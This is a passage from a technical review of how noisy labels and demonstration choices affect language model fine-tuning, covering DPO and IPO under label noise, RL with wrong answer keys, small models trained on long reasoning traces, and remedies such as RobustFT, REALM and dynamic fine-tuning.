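In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested a more realistic source of errors. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations for 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, its labels agreed with the original ones 57–62% of the time, while people agree with each other about 63% of the time.

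They trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels and compared each with a model trained on the original labels. The models trained on the classifier's labels won or tied 33–39% of comparisons with DPO and 55–94% with IPO. The researchers conclude that IPO is the most robust method.

In their results on two other datasets, IPO models trained on the classifier's labels usually lost to IPO models trained on random labels. IPO may therefore have learned little from the labels, in which case its similar results with original and classifier labels would not show robustness. By contrast, DPO models trained on the classifier's labels beat those trained on random labels in nearly every case.

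The DPO results also provide a rough check of the theory. About 50,000 classifier labels were as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. If labels are right 57–62% of the time, the factor $1/(1-2e)^2$ is between 17 and 51, so the theory predicts the equivalent of about 1,000 to 2,900 original labels. The classifier's errors are not random, so the close match may be partly luck.

Mixing in the swapped loss, as cDPO does, helped the 0.6B model. With a mixing rate of 0.4, it won or tied 67% of comparisons with the original-label model, up from 37%, though three quarters of the gain came from ties.

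Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, flipped the preference labels on 20% of the training pairs and measured how far each method's win rate fell on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended instructions. The drop was 8.7% for DPO, 5.4% and 4.1% for two methods that weight individual tokens, and 2.9% for their own method, which penalises tokens in the rejected response that have become unusually likely relative to the reference model. It is not obvious why this penalty protects against flipped labels, since the rejected response in a flipped pair is the better one. Their method also had the highest win rate with clean labels, so its smaller drop is not explained by having learned less in the first place.

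### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

RL with verifiable rewards does not use preferences, but the answers it checks against can be wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong answer matters only if the model sometimes produces it. If the answer key gives 520 for 372 + 158 and the model never writes 520, all its attempts get the same reward, so the problem has no effect on the weights. The researchers call this inactive noise. If the model does sometimes write 520, RL reinforces the mistake, which they call active noise. By contrast, SFT pushes the model almost as hard as possible toward a wrong answer it would never write.

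They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct answers with text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the model had just produced. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Wrong answer labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
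|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model averaged 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 on the other tests. With 90% inactive noise, only 80 problems had usable answers, yet the model improved by more than 11 points in mathematics. Much of the gain must therefore require very few correct labels, perhaps because the model mainly learns to present its answers properly. With 90% active noise, both averages ended below their starting values.

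Early in training with half the labels wrong, the model's most common answer became more accurate on mislabelled problems almost as fast as on correctly labelled ones. Learning from the correct labels improved its answers to the mislabelled problems too, until the wrong labels began to limit its improvement. Yang and colleagues used this to correct labels during training, replacing the given label when one answer stayed the most common and its share of attempts was rising. At 50% noise, this raised the mathematics average from 35.5 to 41.9 with active noise and from 36.1 to 44.9 with inactive noise.

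### Why equal error rates are not equal doses

None of these experiments tested SFT and a preference method on the same task with comparable noise. Comparing results across studies does not solve this, because flipping 20% of preference pairs and making 20% of demonstrations wrong do not damage the training data equally.

Much of a wrong demonstration can still be useful for SFT, as with the failing programs that Chandra and colleagues used. But a DPO update concentrates on where the two responses differ. If a working program and a failing one differ in a single line, training on the pair with its preference label flipped mostly teaches the model the faulty line and makes the correct one less likely.

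A preference pair with a flipped label may do little harm if the two responses are almost equally good. A demonstration can be wrong in many ways, from making a small mistake to answering a different question.

SFT can also work when most labels are wrong, if the wrong labels are spread over many different answers. Preference-based training can't tolerate as much random error, because a preference label has only two possible values and flipping half of the labels at random leaves nothing to learn.

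Finally, preference training usually starts from a model that has already had SFT and so has most of the skills it needs, whereas SFT may have to teach the task itself. If the preference labels are random, the model may gain nothing or get slightly worse, but it starts with those skills.

On a task with two answers, supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training can be given the same amount of noise, because a flipped pair and a wrong label contain the same information. The two losses can also be identical, as the Quora example showed, so pairing the answers does not by itself protect against noise. Setting $\beta$ below 1 makes the model favour the majority label more strongly, which reduces errors in sampled answers if that label is right.

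Programming problems would allow a fairer test on longer responses. Researchers could collect one working and one failing program for each problem, then corrupt the same share of problems for both methods. On the corrupted problems, SFT would train on the failing program, and DPO would train on the pair with its labels reversed. Both methods would start from the same checkpoint and process the same number of tokens, and unit tests would score the trained models' programs.

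## What do small models learn from demonstrations of reasoning?

Qwen3-14B-Base needed several epochs of training on long reasoning traces before its scores outside mathematics recovered. Models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer often do not recover fully, even in mathematics, and many do better when trained on short worked solutions. The best demonstrations for a large model may therefore be a poor choice for a small one.

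### Long traces or short ones

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They compared teachers in two pairs. In the first, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant of the same size, wrote short ones. In the second, both teachers were ordinary assistants, one with 72 billion parameters and the other with 3 billion. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers had solved, and trained each student for two epochs. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

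| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
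| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student model up to 3B parameters did better when trained on short reasoning traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. Among the small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the largest gap, scoring seven points lower with long traces than with short ones. The gap also appeared on the two tests with the most problems, at 10.7 points on MATH and 7.9 on GSM8K.

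The evidence that small models learn better from smaller teachers is weaker. The 3B teacher was better only for students up to 1.5B, and its advantage for Qwen2.5-1.5B was less than a point. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a pair of teachers from each of the Gemma and Llama families. Students up to 3B did worse with the larger teacher in seven of ten cases, but by more than a point in only one of those. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.67 points. These results give developers good reason to try short traces with a small model, but little reason to look for a weak teacher.

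Li and colleagues' remedy, Mix Distillation, has two versions. One uses one long trace for every four short ones, and the other uses one large-teacher solution for every four small-teacher solutions.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Mixed lengths | Large teacher | Small teacher | Mixed teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 35.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

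Responses averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces, 576 after short ones and 1,249 after the mixture. The mixture also produced higher accuracy than either type of trace alone. A model that wrote a long response at random one time in five would have a similar average length, about 1,140 tokens, but its accuracy would fall between the two separate scores. Either the model uses long reasoning only for problems that need it, or it adds a little checking to otherwise short solutions. In the one example that Li and colleagues print, it tries an alternative approach and then stops with the right answer.

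They chose the one-to-four ratio because it gave the best average on the same five tests, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Both student models have 3 billion parameters, so the remedy is untested on the smaller models, where the gap was widest.

### The fall and the recovery

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, asked whether small models simply need more long traces. They fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on correct traces by DeepSeek-R1. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 220,000 traces, each for a different problem. They scored each model by its average accuracy on MATH500 and two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

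After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, models of every family and size tested were less accurate and wrote much longer responses. Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%.

With more traces, accuracy rose and responses became shorter. The 14B model was well above its original score after 16,000 traces, and after 32,000 it reached 66% with responses of about 4,000 tokens. The 7B model reached 53% with about 5,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to pass its original score, and then only slightly. The two smallest Qwen and Gemma models never regained their original scores. After 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

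Luo and colleagues used larger batches and fewer epochs for the larger sets, so by their listed settings every run, including those on 8,000 traces, made between 3,000 and 4,000 updates. As the sets grew, the batch size rose from 8 to 128 while the learning rate stayed the same. Some of the damage at 8,000 traces may therefore come from noisy updates on small batches, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of having too few different traces.

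Luo and colleagues propose that a model first copies the look of long reasoning and learns the skill later. They counted a response as reflective if it contained a phrase such as "double-check" and GPT-4o-mini also judged that it reconsidered its own work. In the Qwen models, the share of reflective responses to MATH500 rose from below 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. For the 1.5B and 3B models, reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others, regardless of training set size. This fits the proposal, although harder problems might explain both the reflection and the extra length.

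The second part of the proposal is that errors have more chances to accumulate in longer responses. Competition problems also test knowledge and strategy, so Luo and colleagues wrote a simpler test of 400 arithmetic expressions. Each has 5 to 15 operations on numbers from 1 to 100, and every intermediate result is a whole number. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 8,000 traces, its accuracy on this test fell by 30%, while its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Accuracy recovered with training on more traces, as it had on the competition problems.

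With six times as many tokens, even a small error rate can do a lot of damage. Many of the extra operations are checks, but a check repairs a mistake only if the model can get the step right on a second attempt. Luo and colleagues give an example where it didn't. Asked for the value of (14×21×38+32+23+31+3)−11+59+71+60, Qwen2.5-3B originally gave the right answer, 11,440, in a few lines. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, it calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290, made the same mistake each time it checked, and finally answered 11,430.

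After training on 64,000 traces, the same model again wrote a long response full of checks, but this time every step was correct. So length alone does not make an answer wrong. The arithmetic test is also weaker evidence that errors accumulate than Luo and colleagues suggest, because they did not vary length separately from training. A badly trained model might make more mistakes per step as well as take more steps.

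### What the fall does to later reinforcement learning

A developer might accept a temporary loss if RL came next. Luo and colleagues ran GRPO, the RL algorithm described earlier, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Before RL, each model had undergone SFT on 8,000 traces, 128,000 traces or none. The problems came from MATH, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

Throughout RL, the models trained on 8,000 traces remained less accurate than the models without SFT and gave longer responses. The models trained on 128,000 traces improved fastest and finished with the highest accuracy. This was true even of the 0.5B model, which SFT had left below its original score. After RL, it was 13% more accurate than the model without SFT and over 60% more accurate than it had been before RL.

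The 0.5B model must therefore have learned something from SFT on long traces that did not show up in its accuracy. A model without such training rarely produces long reasoning, so RL has little of it to reward. A model trained on 128,000 traces produces plenty, some of it good, and RL can reinforce the attempts that reach an answer. The limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt probably helped too, because an attempt that exceeded it could hardly be rewarded. Response lengths dropped quickly early in RL.

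### Four sizes, one set of traces

Luo and colleagues varied the amount of data, whereas *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* varied the model, training four Qwen3 base models for eight epochs each on the same 20,480 mathematics traces. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Final length on GPQA (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
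| 1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.0 → 33.7 | 28,200 |
| 4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 18,800 |
| 8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 14,000 |
| 14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 9,000 |

The 1.7B model ended slightly worse at mathematics, even though every demonstration was about mathematics. It gained nearly 12 points on MMLU-Pro and rose from 41.8% to 59.4% on HaluEval, which the paper overlooks when it describes the model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks.

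After training on the long solutions, the 1.7B model's final responses to science questions averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. Most of them probably never reached an answer, which would explain why it scored 9.4% on a test where guessing gives 25%. After training on the short solutions instead, the same model averaged 1,800 tokens per response and scored 27.1%. That is hardly better than guessing, so the short solutions mainly taught it to give an answer. It also scored 0.7 to 6.9 points higher with short solutions than with long ones on the other four tests in the table and on AIME 2024.

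At 4 billion parameters, long traces were clearly better for mathematics, with 86.2% on MATH500 against 74.3% for short solutions. Long traces start to beat short ones somewhere between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in these experiments, and between 3 and 7 billion in Li and colleagues' experiments. The exact point probably depends on the model family and the traces, so 3 billion is only a convenient dividing line.

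### Getting stuck in a loop

Such long outputs can arise when a model repeats itself. On one problem about prime numbers, the trained 1.7B model found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The 14B model checked each candidate, confirmed the result in another way and answered. Pipis and colleagues (2025) also examine looping in small models.

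A small error in learning when to move on is enough to cause a loop. Suppose that after each check, a model starts the same check again with probability $r$. The average number of checks is then

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

which is 2 for $r = 0.5$, 10 for $r = 0.9$ and 100 for $r = 0.99$. At 300 tokens per check, 100 checks would nearly fill the 32,768-token limit. If the program always picks the most likely continuation, any $r$ above 0.5 traps the model for good, unless the growing text changes the probability.

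Li and colleagues generated responses this way, and they describe a student trained on long traces that repeated its thoughts and failed to stop. Luo and colleagues avoided the method because it makes models with long outputs repeat themselves. The method may therefore explain part of the gap between long and short traces in the first table. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since with random sampling Luo and colleagues' models still got worse and the 1.7B model still looped.

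*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also looked for the words that the 1.7B model had failed to learn. It compared the probabilities that the trained 14B and 1.7B models gave to each token in 11 long training responses, about 122,000 tokens in all. The 14B model gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. Among the words where its lead was largest, "therefore" appeared 233 times, "alternatively" 91 times and "wait" 78 times. The paper concludes that the small model learns local calculations fairly well but does not learn when to reconsider or change method.

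That conclusion fits the looping, but the word counts support it only weakly. The 14B model had a large lead on 11,305 tokens, about 2% of which were "therefore", and words like this are common in any written solution. Both models had trained on these responses eight times, so part of the larger model's lead may come from memorisation.

### Correct answers with invalid steps

Final answers alone cannot show whether a model has learned the procedure in its demonstrations. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, investigated this question with iGSM, which generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each solution needs, so a program can check every step. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on these problems alone. This is not fine-tuning of a pretrained model, but it does isolate what a small network learns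 from perfectly clean reasoning.

In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, each manatee has 18 of one organ and 21 of another, and the goal is to find the number of organs per marsh. A valid trace adds the two organ counts and multiplies the sum by the number of manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps every value between 0 and 22. The check requires each step to use the right quantities, not just the right numbers. Adding 18 to the number of manatees would give the same sum, because there are also 21 manatees, but the step would be invalid.

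The training problems needed up to 15 operations.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces contained no formatting or arithmetic errors. They used a quantity that the problem did not call for, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem. Most of the other invalid traces broke the expected format. A wrong step often leaves the answer unchanged, because there are only 23 possible values and multiplication by zero is frequent. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%. The 31.6% figure is therefore probably higher than it would be with ordinary arithmetic.

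Puduppully and colleagues then shuffled the tokens at the start of each demonstration trace, about a fifth of the trace on average, and left the rest intact. The resulting model reproduced the scrambled opening, so none of its traces passed the check. It still solved 83.9% of the 20-operation problems, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on clean traces and 18.0% for one trained without traces. A partly unreadable trace can evidently still help a model calculate, much as wrong solutions helped the models of Chandra and colleagues.

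Traces from unrelated problems gave no such help. A model trained on them still solved 81.7% of problems within the training range, but the model without traces solved 87.6%. The model trained on unrelated traces could apparently solve the shorter problems internally, and wrote an irrelevant trace only because its demonstrations had one.

The models also copied how selective their demonstrations were. When the demonstrations calculated only the necessary quantities, 99.9% of the models' traces for 15-operation problems did too, compared with 40.2% when the demonstrations calculated everything. Concise traces here largely reflect the training data, though they may look like planning.

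### Four explanations for the struggle

The simplest explanation is limited capacity, since a small network may not have room for both the calculations and the decisions that control a long trace. The results for the four Qwen3 models broadly support this, as the smallest got slightly worse at mathematics and coding while the largest gained the most in both. The 0.5B and 1B models also fit this explanation, because they still scored below their original levels after training on 220,000 traces. However, larger models in a family also learn more during pretraining, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. Capacity also cannot have been an absolute limit for the 0.5B model, because RL later raised its score above the original without adding parameters.

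Li and colleagues compare two models of the same size, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Long traces disadvantaged the specialist much less, and it gained more from a large teacher. Subject knowledge therefore matters independently of size. A model that already calculates well may have more training signal left for learning when to check or stop, though no experiment here tests that directly. The specialist had also been trained on more mathematical text, so the traces were probably closer to its training data.

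That points to a third explanation, the difference between the teacher's writing and the student's. In Li and colleagues' tests, base models showed a larger gap than instruction-tuned ones, perhaps because instruction tuning had already accustomed the latter to worked solutions. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the difference directly, although with larger students. Each student read a DeepSeek-R1 trace, judged how much of the opening it needed to solve the problem, and then completed the solution itself. If the answer was right, the researchers trained the student on the teacher's opening plus its own ending.

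| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 47.5 |
| Full traces | 36.0 | 48.3 |
| First 32 tokens of a trace only | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| Teacher's opening, student's ending | 39.6 | 51.1 |

These are average scores on four mathematics tests. Training on the first 32 tokens did about as well as training on entire traces, which suggests that the students learned little from the rest. The mixed traces did better than either, but they also left out the teacher's later hesitations, so closeness may not be the only reason. Distance can be overcome, because Luo and colleagues' larger models recovered when trained on more of the same teacher's traces.

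The fourth explanation is too little training, which accounts for part of the original finding. Li and colleagues used at most 7,500 traces, close to the number that made even a 14B model worse in *Through the Valley*. With more traces, Qwen2.5-1.5B broke even. More passes over the same traces are less reliable for small models. Qwen3-1.7B got no better at mathematics in eight epochs, and even Qwen3-4B peaked early when Kopiczko and colleagues repeated small sets of traces.

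One apparent exception is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, which rose from 3.9% to 38.0% on MATH500 in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Before training, its responses averaged 29,200 tokens, so it was probably failing to finish. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning to give an answer. Its coding score reached only 2.7%.

Small models can nevertheless become good at reasoning. Luo and colleagues cite DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 that surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics. Its developers applied RL to a model already trained on many long traces. The 0.5B model improved in the same way, on a smaller scale. Both cases suggest that long traces can be worth using below 3 billion parameters if there are very many of them and RL follows. A developer who has only a few thousand traces and cannot use RL will probably do better with short solutions or a mostly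 short mixture.

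## Which changes to the data or the loss reduce the damage?

A developer with flawed demonstrations can repair them, limit how closely the model fits them, or change the loss so that suspicious targets count for less. Most of these remedies require guessing which targets are wrong, and many treat a target as wrong if the model assigns it a low probability. This rule catches an error such as 372 + 158 = 520, but it also rejects a correct product code that the model has never seen.

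### Relabelling suspect answers

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, repair a dataset before SFT, using only the model they are about to train:

1. The model answers every training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reviewing that reasoning.
2. A check compares both answers with the given label. If they are consistent, the example counts as clean.
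3. For each remaining example, the program finds the most similar clean examples (three by default), adds them to the prompt and has the model answer again.
4. A review step combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one into a new label.
5. SFT uses the clean examples and the half of the relabelled ones where the model was most confident in step 3. The program discards the rest.

The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B on five question-answering and classification datasets with 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels corrupted. The SelfLabel baseline apparently trains on the model's own answers and ignores the given labels, since its scores do not depend on the noise rate.

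| Test | Untuned | SelfLabel | SFT, 30% noise | SFT, 70% noise | RobustFT, 30% noise | RobustFT, 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 64.7 | 59.5 | 37.3 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 82.7 | 82.1 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 32.8 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 66.4 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
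| FPB (financial sentiment) | 75.5 | 82.8 | 79.7 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 76.2 |

RobustFT prevents the collapse, but its gains over the untuned model are much smaller, between 0.7 and 8.9 points. On MMLU, its score falls by only 0.6 points as the noise rises from 30% to 70%. It can be this stable because, at 70% noise, most of its training targets are either the model's own answers or labels that agree with them. On financial sentiment, ignoring all the labels worked better than RobustFT at 50% and 70% noise. The comparison also has no model trained on clean labels, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance RobustFT recovers.

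At 30% noise, leaving out the check in step 2 lowered the MMLU score from 68.2 to 65.3, the same score as the untuned model. Leaving out the final selection lowered it to 65.7, while leaving out the review step lowered it by only 0.2 points. The benefit therefore comes mostly from being selective about the data, and the elaborate relabelling adds little.

Luo and colleagues do not report how much compute their method uses, but it requires a direct answer and several rounds of reasoning for every example, and at least two further generations for every suspect example. The method can also discard what the developer most wants to teach, because it treats a correct label as an error if the model cannot work it out.

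### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Knowing who wrote each label provides evidence that does not come only from the model. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 and learn it together with the model's weights. If there are $K$ possible answers, they assume that the annotator gives label $y$ with probability

$$\beta_i\, p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

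The first term covers labels that follow the model's prediction, and the second covers random guesses. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. The program lists the possible answers in the prompt as letters and computes the model's probabilities over those letters only.
2. It mixes them with random guessing, using the current $\beta_i$ of the annotator who supplied the label.
3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the mixed probability of that label.
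4. Each update changes both the model's weights and $\beta_i$, with a separate learning rate for the reliabilities.

Differentiating this loss shows how it protects the model. The push on the label's logit is the ordinary SFT push, $1-p$, multiplied by

$$\frac{\beta_i\, p}{\beta_i\, p + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the label. Suppose there are four options and the model gives the label a probability of 0.1. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.78, so the model learns almost as much as in SFT. If it is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.04. When $\beta_i$ is 1, the loss is ordinary SFT.

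The main tests used real labels from crowd workers and trained raters. For each dataset, Ghiasvand and colleagues combined the annotators who agreed most with the correct labels and those who agreed least, which exaggerates the usual spread in quality. They compared REALM with plain SFT, majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's pattern of errors and chooses the most likely label before training starts. These are accuracies for Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters:

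| Dataset | SFT, one label per item | REALM, one label per item | Majority vote, all labels | Dawid–Skene, all labels | REALM, all labels | SFT on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

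REALM helps most when each item has a single label, because voting is then impossible. It doesn't help on the emotions dataset, whose trained raters were all about equally good. Models trained on that dataset's labels still scored about eight points lower than models trained on correct ones, so a dataset can be noisy even when no particular annotator is at fault.

In simulations with three annotators, REALM did better than plain SFT in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. In the most dramatic result, the annotators were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, and a 780-million-parameter model scored 76.5% on PIQA with REALM and 26.3% with SFT. This result needs some caution because PIQA questions have only two options, so an annotator who is right 10% of the time is reversing most of the answers. SFT learned the reversed task, which most of the labels supported. REALM could have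 done the same by trusting the two bad annotators, and the model's existing knowledge probably prevented this. In a smaller model, accuracy on PIQA fell from 65.7% to 40.9% when REALM learned the annotators' reliabilities too slowly.

The method adds one number per annotator, which takes very little extra compute, but it requires a record of who supplied each label and adds another learning rate to tune. It works only for tasks with a fixed list of answers. It also gives each annotator a single reliability score per task, so it would miss someone who labels most reviews well but always misreads sarcasm.

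### Stopping early and training fewer weights

Early stopping needs no information about individual labels. It relies on the model learning the pattern that most examples share before it memorises the exceptions. For example, suppose 20 of 100 similar reviews have flipped labels. When the model gives the true label a probability of 0.5, the 80 correct examples push that label's logit up by 40 in total and the flipped ones push it down by 10. At a probability of 0.9, the correct examples push it up by only 8 and the flipped ones push it down by 18. The two balance at 0.8, where the model can lower its loss further only by telling the reviews apart and memorising the wrong labels.

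*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites evidence for this order from Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022), who found that BERT went through phases of fitting, settling and memorisation on noisy data. Ghiasvand and colleagues saw a small version of this pattern when they extended plain SFT on noisy ARC labels from 200 to 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.1%. However, REALM was already 2.0 points ahead of plain SFT at 200 steps, so stopping there had not removed the damage.

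Early stopping cannot help when the errors form the easiest pattern to learn, as with reversed PIQA labels or an annotator who misses all sarcasm. It also conflicts with the finding that training on long reasoning traces often requires many epochs. Finding the best moment to stop may also require trusted labels, as the weak-to-strong experiments showed.

LoRA might limit memorisation because it trains far fewer weights. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) found LoRA and similar methods generally more robust than full fine-tuning when 20–60% of labels were wrong. In its own comparison, however, full fine-tuning did slightly better. With 40% of sentiment labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. The SFT models that collapsed in the RobustFT experiments had also been trained with LoRA, and for only two epochs.

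A LoRA adapter can have many more weights than its training labels have bits. At rank 8, it adds 65,536 weights to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, while 10,000 yes-or-no labels contain at most 10,000 bits. LoRA may slow memorisation, but relying on it as the only protection is unsafe.

### Weighting each token by its probability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, change the loss itself. They start by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over responses that the model might write. For a prompt $x$ with demonstrated response $y^*$,

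$$-\nabla \ln p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\; \nabla \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The two probabilities cancel, leaving only the term for $y^*$. In this form, the equation resembles the policy gradient, the basic update of RL, which averages reward times $\nabla \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own responses. Here the reward is 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and each response has an extra weight of one over its probability. If the model would write the demonstration once in a thousand attempts, that weight is 1,000.

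Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the response's probability to cancel this weight. A whole response is far too improbable for this to work directly. With 300 tokens at a probability of 0.8 each, the factor would be about $10^{-29}$. DFT therefore applies the correction to each token:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_k \mathrm{sg}\bigl[p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr] \ln p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

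The symbol sg means that training treats the bracketed factor as a constant. The gradient for one token is then $-p\,\nabla \ln p$, which equals $-\nabla p$. SFT raises the logarithm of the target's probability, whereas DFT raises the probability itself. In the three-token example, with starting probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradients are:

| Target | SFT gradient | DFT gradient |
|---|---|---|
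| Third token (probability 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | (0.07, 0.02, −0.09) |
| First token (probability 0.7) | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.21, 0.14, 0.07) |

DFT reduces the pull on the surprising token from 0.9 to 0.09, but the pull on the expected one only from 0.3 to 0.21. The surprising token therefore gets less than half the pull of the expected one. The pull under DFT is strongest, at 0.25, for tokens with a probability of 0.5.

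The derivation explains the form of DFT's loss better than it explains why DFT works. Wu and colleagues attribute very large and unstable gradients in SFT to a weight of one over the probability, but SFT never samples responses, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the target token's logit cannot exceed 1 in magnitude. The version of DFT closest to the theory, which weights whole responses, left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8% on five mathematics tests, about where it started, while the version that weights individual tokens reached 31.6%.

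DFT also changes what the model learns from conflicting demonstrations. When 90% of the answers to 372 + 158 were 530 and 10% were 520, SFT matched those shares. Under DFT, if the model gives 530 probability $p$ and 520 probability $1-p$, the average push on the logit of 530 is $0.9\,p(1-p) - 0.1\,p(1-p)$. This is always positive, so 530 ends up with all the probability. The loss $1-p$ is, up to a constant factor, the mean absolute error, which has long been used to handle noisy labels in classification. But a 60–40 split between two good ways to open a solution would become 100–0 for the same reason, so DFT may also reduce variety.

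Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath. DFT had the higher average in every case:

| Model | Untuned | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

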